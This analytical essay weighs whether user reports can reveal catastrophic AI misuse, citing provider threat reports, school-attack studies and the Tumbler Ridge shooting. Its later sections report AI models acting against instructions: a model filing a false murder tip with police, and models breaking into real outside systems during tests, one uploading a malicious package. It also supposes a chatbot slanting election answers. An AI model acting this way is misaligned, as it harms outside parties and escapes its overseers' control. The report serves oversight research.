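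Neither company credits a user report for any of the 30. Anthropic's report also has chapters on cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud, but they don't explain what first drew the company's attention.

The three tips came from organisations that investigate such operations professionally. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation behind a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious activity in Kenya, and Meta told OpenAI about an account, probably in Russia, that was being used to write articles about African politics. All three cases were influence operations, which have to publish their output to have any effect.

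The origin is known for only 16 cases. Even if user reports had started 17% of all such cases, a random sample of 16 would include none that began with a user report about one time in twenty. The sample also isn't random, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and threat teams tend to write up what they found themselves. User reports may have started some of the 14 cases with no known origin, or prompted an "internal investigation" without being mentioned. Most of the 30 cases were also far from catastrophic.

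Two other sources support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* web page lists how the company notices suspicious activity: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. User reports are not on the list, though the enforcement team may read them. In an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic credits automated safeguards and its own investigators. The analysis is better evidence than the case studies because it doesn't depend on which operations were most interesting to write about.

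Google's cases are harder to sort this way. For a January 2025 report on misuse of Gemini, its threat analysts started with government-backed groups they already tracked and looked at how those groups had used the chatbot. This method finds known adversaries with or without user reports, but it would miss anyone the analysts weren't already tracking.

### Child-safety reports as a comparison

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content. Most of the reports probably began with automated scanning, so they show how much a provider can find when offenders won't report themselves.

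OpenAI gives no separate figure for user reports. The nearest figure is the 1,527 reports of child sexual exploitation that Character.AI confirmed in three months of 2025. The ratio between that figure and OpenAI's would mean little, because the companies' products, reporting periods and counting methods differ. Together, the two figures show that people report this kind of harm and that software finds it.

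Neither user reports nor automated matching is a good guide to catastrophic misuse. Software can compare an uploaded picture with known illegal pictures, and a match is strong evidence of a crime, but no comparable collection of known plots exists. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask about a virus in the same words.

### Evidence that the conversation does not contain

Anthropic's biology cases show that it can be hard to tell from a conversation whether a user's work is dangerous, even for a company that can read all of it. In May 2026 its safety classifier, a program that screens requests, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic was concerned partly because the research was to take place at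 a military institute, and its investigators looked further into the case even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with Claude's help, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts working on new compounds. The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its five case studies intended harm.

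For deception, the important evidence may lie outside the conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic found a network of dating apps in which more than 4,700 AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play with a companion chatbot. Anthropic could not tell from any exchange that the apps advertised their personas as real people and charged for the conversations, but the customers knew what the app had promised and what they had paid. The operators' software tracked which customers had begun to suspect that they were talking to a machine.

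The Kenyan operation was ambiguous in the same way. Its operator asked Claude for batches of 50 posts praising a government minister, and used the same template to advertise shops. Requests like these look like marketing. The deception became visible only when accounts posing as independent citizens published the posts.

A provider also cannot see what happens on other people's computers. One customer used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on locally installed models, so banning the customer's account did not shut it down. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of this only because the user came back later that month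 and asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

The first premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is also a weaker objection to user reports than it seems, because it also counts against automated detection. If a group runs a downloadable model on its own machines, no provider has a log of its conversations, and a report from someone who sees the group or its victims may be the only warning.

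### Accomplices and colleagues

Many people who misuse AI models work with others. The operations that Anthropic and OpenAI stopped included a weapons cell in Yemen, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that included two undergraduates, and a Chinese influence programme with at least hundreds of staff. Any of these people could in principle have reported the others. The chikungunya request came through an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developers knew that the safety classifiers were blocking some of their customers.

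Most accomplices have the same reasons as the misuser to stay silent, and the rest may not understand what they are part of. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian operation that recruited people in Latin America to do research for a fake institute. OpenAI concluded that they had worked in good faith and did not know who they were working for.

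Weapons programmes have hidden their purpose from their own scientists in the same way. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the true purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. A scientist at a modern equivalent might see every experiment without realising there was anything to report. Someone in the inner circle would know, but would probably need a whistleblowing channel with strong protection rather than a report button in a chatbot.

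### What averted school attacks suggest about friends and relatives

A lone plotter usually has friends, classmates or relatives who might know of the plan. Research on school attacks gives the best evidence of how often such people do know. The US Secret Service and the Department of Education studied 37 attacks for the *Safe School Initiative*, which reported in 2002. In 30 of them (81%), at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning the attack. In 28 of those 30, someone who knew was a friend, schoolmate or sibling.

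This knowledge did not prevent any of the 37 attacks. In *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), the Secret Service examined 67 plots from 2006 to 2018 that were stopped. Friends, classmates and other peers were the people who most often noticed the plotters' communications about an attack, and the agency concluded that students are best placed to spot and report such behaviour.

Neither study shows how likely a peer is to report a plot, because the first includes only attacks that took place and the second only plots that came to light. Together they show that plots often have witnesses, sometimes even when the plotter acts alone, and that witnesses' reports have prevented attacks.

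It is less clear how far the lessons from school plots apply to catastrophic misuse of AI. Pupils see the same few hundred people every day, and many school plotters talk about their grievances, whereas an experienced weapons scientist has more reason to be discreet and more practice at it. But AI makes the greatest difference to people who lack the skills to do harm alone, and they are probably more likely to confide in somebody. Anthropic makes the related point that open malice among its own users is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Peers may therefore be more likely to notice the new danger that AI adds than the older danger from states.

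A friend who hears about a plot would normally tell a parent, a teacher or the police, which is usually the right choice because a chatbot company cannot intervene in person, for example by searching a bedroom. The provider's channel matters more for witnesses who know of no threat against a particular person and may want to stay anonymous, such as a student who saw the chatbot conversation on his flatmate's laptop.

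### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at home and six at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated tools and human investigators identified it as misusing the model to further violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had debated whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the activity did not meet its threshold at the time for alerting police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the attack.

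The case both supports and weakens the sceptical argument. The provider found the account itself, as the sceptics would predict, eight months before anyone died. The failure came after detection, when the company judged the warning too weak to pass on, so a faster or simpler report form would have changed nothing at that stage.

A report might still have changed the judgement. Police had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns and had once taken away guns, which their owner later got back. A message from someone close to the household, naming the user and describing the danger, could have connected the conversations OpenAI knew about with the guns the police knew about. It is unknown whether anyone was in a position to send one. After the shooting, OpenAI found a second account belonging to the attacker, so the ban had not ended the person's use of ChatGPT.

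OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for alerting the police and would have referred the account under the new ones. The lower threshold should catch more cases like this one, but OpenAI will also refer more people who wrote something violent without meaning it. That makes independent confirmation from a witness more valuable.

### Victims, defenders and people who find flaws

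Victims of an attack see its results but never see the attacker's conversation with the model. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably in Cambodia, that posed as law firms and offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had issued public alerts about the scheme. People who knew about the fraud went to the authorities and the public, but few of them could have known that ChatGPT had translated and drafted the messages.

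Security teams can also see an attack without seeing how the attackers used AI to plan it. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers described how a hacking group was stealing data through hotel guest networks. Anthropic could see the group's planning, and found it using Claude to run large parts of its operations, which were aimed mainly at Ukrainian and other European targets. Similarly, journalists at Forbidden Stories described the products of S2T, a commercial surveillance company, three years before Anthropic banned an account that it linked to the firm.

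These outsiders see evidence of misuse but rarely report it to the AI provider. They tell police forces, national cybersecurity agencies, their own customers or the press instead. A provider that relied only on its thumbs-down button would miss these reports, but it could learn of them by reading public alerts, as the Code of Practice already suggests for serious incidents, and by exchanging information with security companies.

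Users can also report a flaw in a model without having seen anyone misuse it. For example, a chemist who finds that a model answers a question it should refuse may be the first person to ask it. The report itself can't reveal a misuser, but it can lead the provider to fix the flaw and search its logs for others who have exploited it, and that search could find misusers. Anthropic's form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats could work this way, although the company presents it as a route for reporting flaws.

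### The tip that Philadelphia police marked as spam

Even someone who receives the evidence directly may not recognise it. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved killings. A person or software at the receiving end marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, along with other actions on real websites that no one had intended, after reviewing its own tests and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

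The police correctly classed the tip as spam, because the information was false. They took no further action, since they had no reason to suspect that an AI model had filed it without permission. They were the only outside witness to a model acting on its own, and they did not recognize the evidence they had. Anthropic had the logs and still took two months to discover the incident.

The case supports the sceptics on recognition, but it also shows that a report needs to reach someone who knows what to look for. A detective would ask whether the tip helped to solve a murder, while an AI company would ask whether one of its models had written it and could check the time of submission against its records.

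### One true report in 5.2 million

Suppose that a provider receives 100,000 reports a week, as in the earlier triage example, or 5.2 million a year. Exactly one describes a real plot to cause mass harm. Triage catches 90% of such reports and wrongly passes 5% of the others. In a year, reviewers receive:

- 0.9 true reports on average (90% of 1)
- about 260,000 false alarms (5% of 5,199,999)

The false alarms come to 5,000 a week. At ten minutes each, they would occupy about 21 full-time reviewers. Those reviewers would spend the year looking for a single real report, which had a one-in-ten chance of never reaching them. If it did arrive, they would already have read tens of thousands of false alarms and might well dismiss it too.

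The calculation shows that a general complaints button is a poor way to detect catastrophic misuse, but it applies much less to a form built for that purpose. If a form for threats of mass harm attracted 2,000 reports a year, one person could read them all in about eight weeks, without automated triage that might discard a true report. Someone with a true report might still use the ordinary button, but in tests by Frik and colleagues, some people with a serious complaint looked for a separate reporting option.

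A second source of evidence helps even more. Suppose that automated safeguards have independently flagged 90% of the accounts in true reports and only 0.1% of the accounts in false alarms. If reviewers began with the reports about flagged accounts, they would have about 260 false alarms a year to read, which would take roughly 43 hours, and there would be an 81% chance that the true report was in that group. Each signal alone would be too weak to act on. The calculation holds only if reports identify the account, the provider still has the conversations, and the safeguards and the people reporting make their errors independently. The gain would be smaller if the same frightening but harmless story both alarmed a reader and triggered the safeguards.

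Deliberate false reports would be more dangerous here than in ordinary moderation, because an accusation of planning a massacre could send police to a dissident's home. The Chinese user whose status reports OpenAI read claimed that colleagues had filed thousands of complaints against one dissident's posts on X. Anthropic found a Chinese operation planning mass reports against Uyghur journalists and an Iranian unit building software for mass reporting. A provider would have to check an accusation against the account's own activity before alerting anyone, so here too a report is most useful as a reason to investigate.

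### Four risks with different witnesses

"Catastrophic misuse" covers dangers that leave very different traces. The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess four named systemic risks for every model it covers, and any others they identify under the process that Samwald and colleagues set out. The last column of the table is a judgement about witnesses and not part of the Code.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Who outside the provider may see it first |
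|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help with attacks or accidents involving such weapons | Colleagues, suppliers, friends or relatives |
| Cyber offence | Help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | The victims' security staff |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model | The person who gave an agent its task, or the owner of a system it entered |
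| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do | People who receive the messages, or whose names appear on them |

The argument that user reports are unlikely to reveal catastrophic misuse is strongest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The misuser wants the answer and so has no reason to report it, the planning can take place in private, and there may be no victims to report anything until it is too late. Some evidence still reaches other people, because two of Anthropic's five biology cases involved grant applications, which people write for funders and reviewers. But a reviewer would see the same ambiguous science as the provider, with less information about who else was involved. Automated detection, checks on who the users are and tips from insiders seem far more promising than reports from the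 public.

Cyber offence is an intermediate case, because attackers won't report themselves but their victims might. Anthropic found one criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. If each company had only a 5% chance of reporting the attack to the right provider, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be about 79%. A harmful chatbot answer has far fewer potential reporters. The main difficulty is that victims would have to know which provider to tell, and stolen data doesn't show which model helped steal it. The report would also arrive after the attack had started, so it could protect later victims but not the first.

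### Loss of control

When a model acts against its instructions, no person is misusing it, so this isn't misuse in the ordinary sense and the assumption that the user will stay silent fails. Someone who asks an AI agent to tidy a mailbox and finds that it has written to strangers has good reason to complain. That person knows what the instruction was, which an outside observer doesn't, and the report can include the agent's record of its actions.

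The owner of a system that an agent enters may be an even better witness. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems outside the company during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

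These incidents had no end user who could report them. The people best placed to notice were the testers, who believed the exercise was contained, and the owners of the systems, who had not agreed to any exercise. A company that discovers an intrusion will investigate it whether the intruder is a person or a program, and unlike a misuser, it wants the matter exposed. The provider may have less reason to want exposure because the report embarrasses it, so a report to a regulator or a body such as CERT/CC would be a useful safeguard.

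Owners still need a way to trace what they saw to a model. A website's records may show the time of a visit and the address it came from, but not that Claude was behind it. Providers could make this easier by publishing the addresses their test agents use and a contact for anyone who receives an unexpected visit. Such a contact would have given the Philadelphia police somewhere to report a tip that looked odd.

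Small events of this kind count under the Code. Samwald and colleagues say a signatory should reassess its whole safety framework if, for example, serious incidents or near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable. The incidents can involve the signatory's own models or similar ones. A strange form submission from one company's agent could therefore be a reason for a competitor to reassess its own framework, but only if the competitor hears about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with one another.

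### Harmful manipulation

Large-scale manipulation has to reach people, so it can't stay entirely within a private conversation with a model. Anthropic found that an operation linked to an Iranian opposition group had used Claude to impersonate a real activist and hold conversations with his contacts. As far as the company knows, the contacts did not realise this. But if any of them had mentioned the messages to the activist, he would have known at once that he had not written them. In another case, about 70 supposedly independent news websites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. An attentive reader of two of the sites could have noticed this, even though each request to rewrite an article looked like routine editing.

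Honest users can also report manipulation by the model itself. Suppose a chatbot gives slanted answers about an election to people who say they live in a particular district. This could happen without anyone misusing the chatbot. Outsiders do not see those conversations, so voters who know the local facts may be the first to notice. According to Dai and colleagues, reports can reveal unknown problems when a provider reads them together, and this would be one such problem.

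However, people persuaded by manipulation are unreliable at reporting it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, which is how a manipulator would want to be seen. The most useful reports would come from people who disagree with the message, know the subject or find their own name on something they did not write. These people are not a representative group, and some will report opinions they merely dislike.

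The size of a post's audience affects both the harm it does and the number of people who could report it. OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single batch generated by a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57. But readers of such posts, like people who see a fake intimate image, will report them to the social network rather than the AI provider. All three tips in the threat reports came from organisations able to connect an operation with an AI provider. For influence operations, a provider may therefore learn more from a direct line to journalists, social networks and rival AI companies than from adding another reporting option under each answer.
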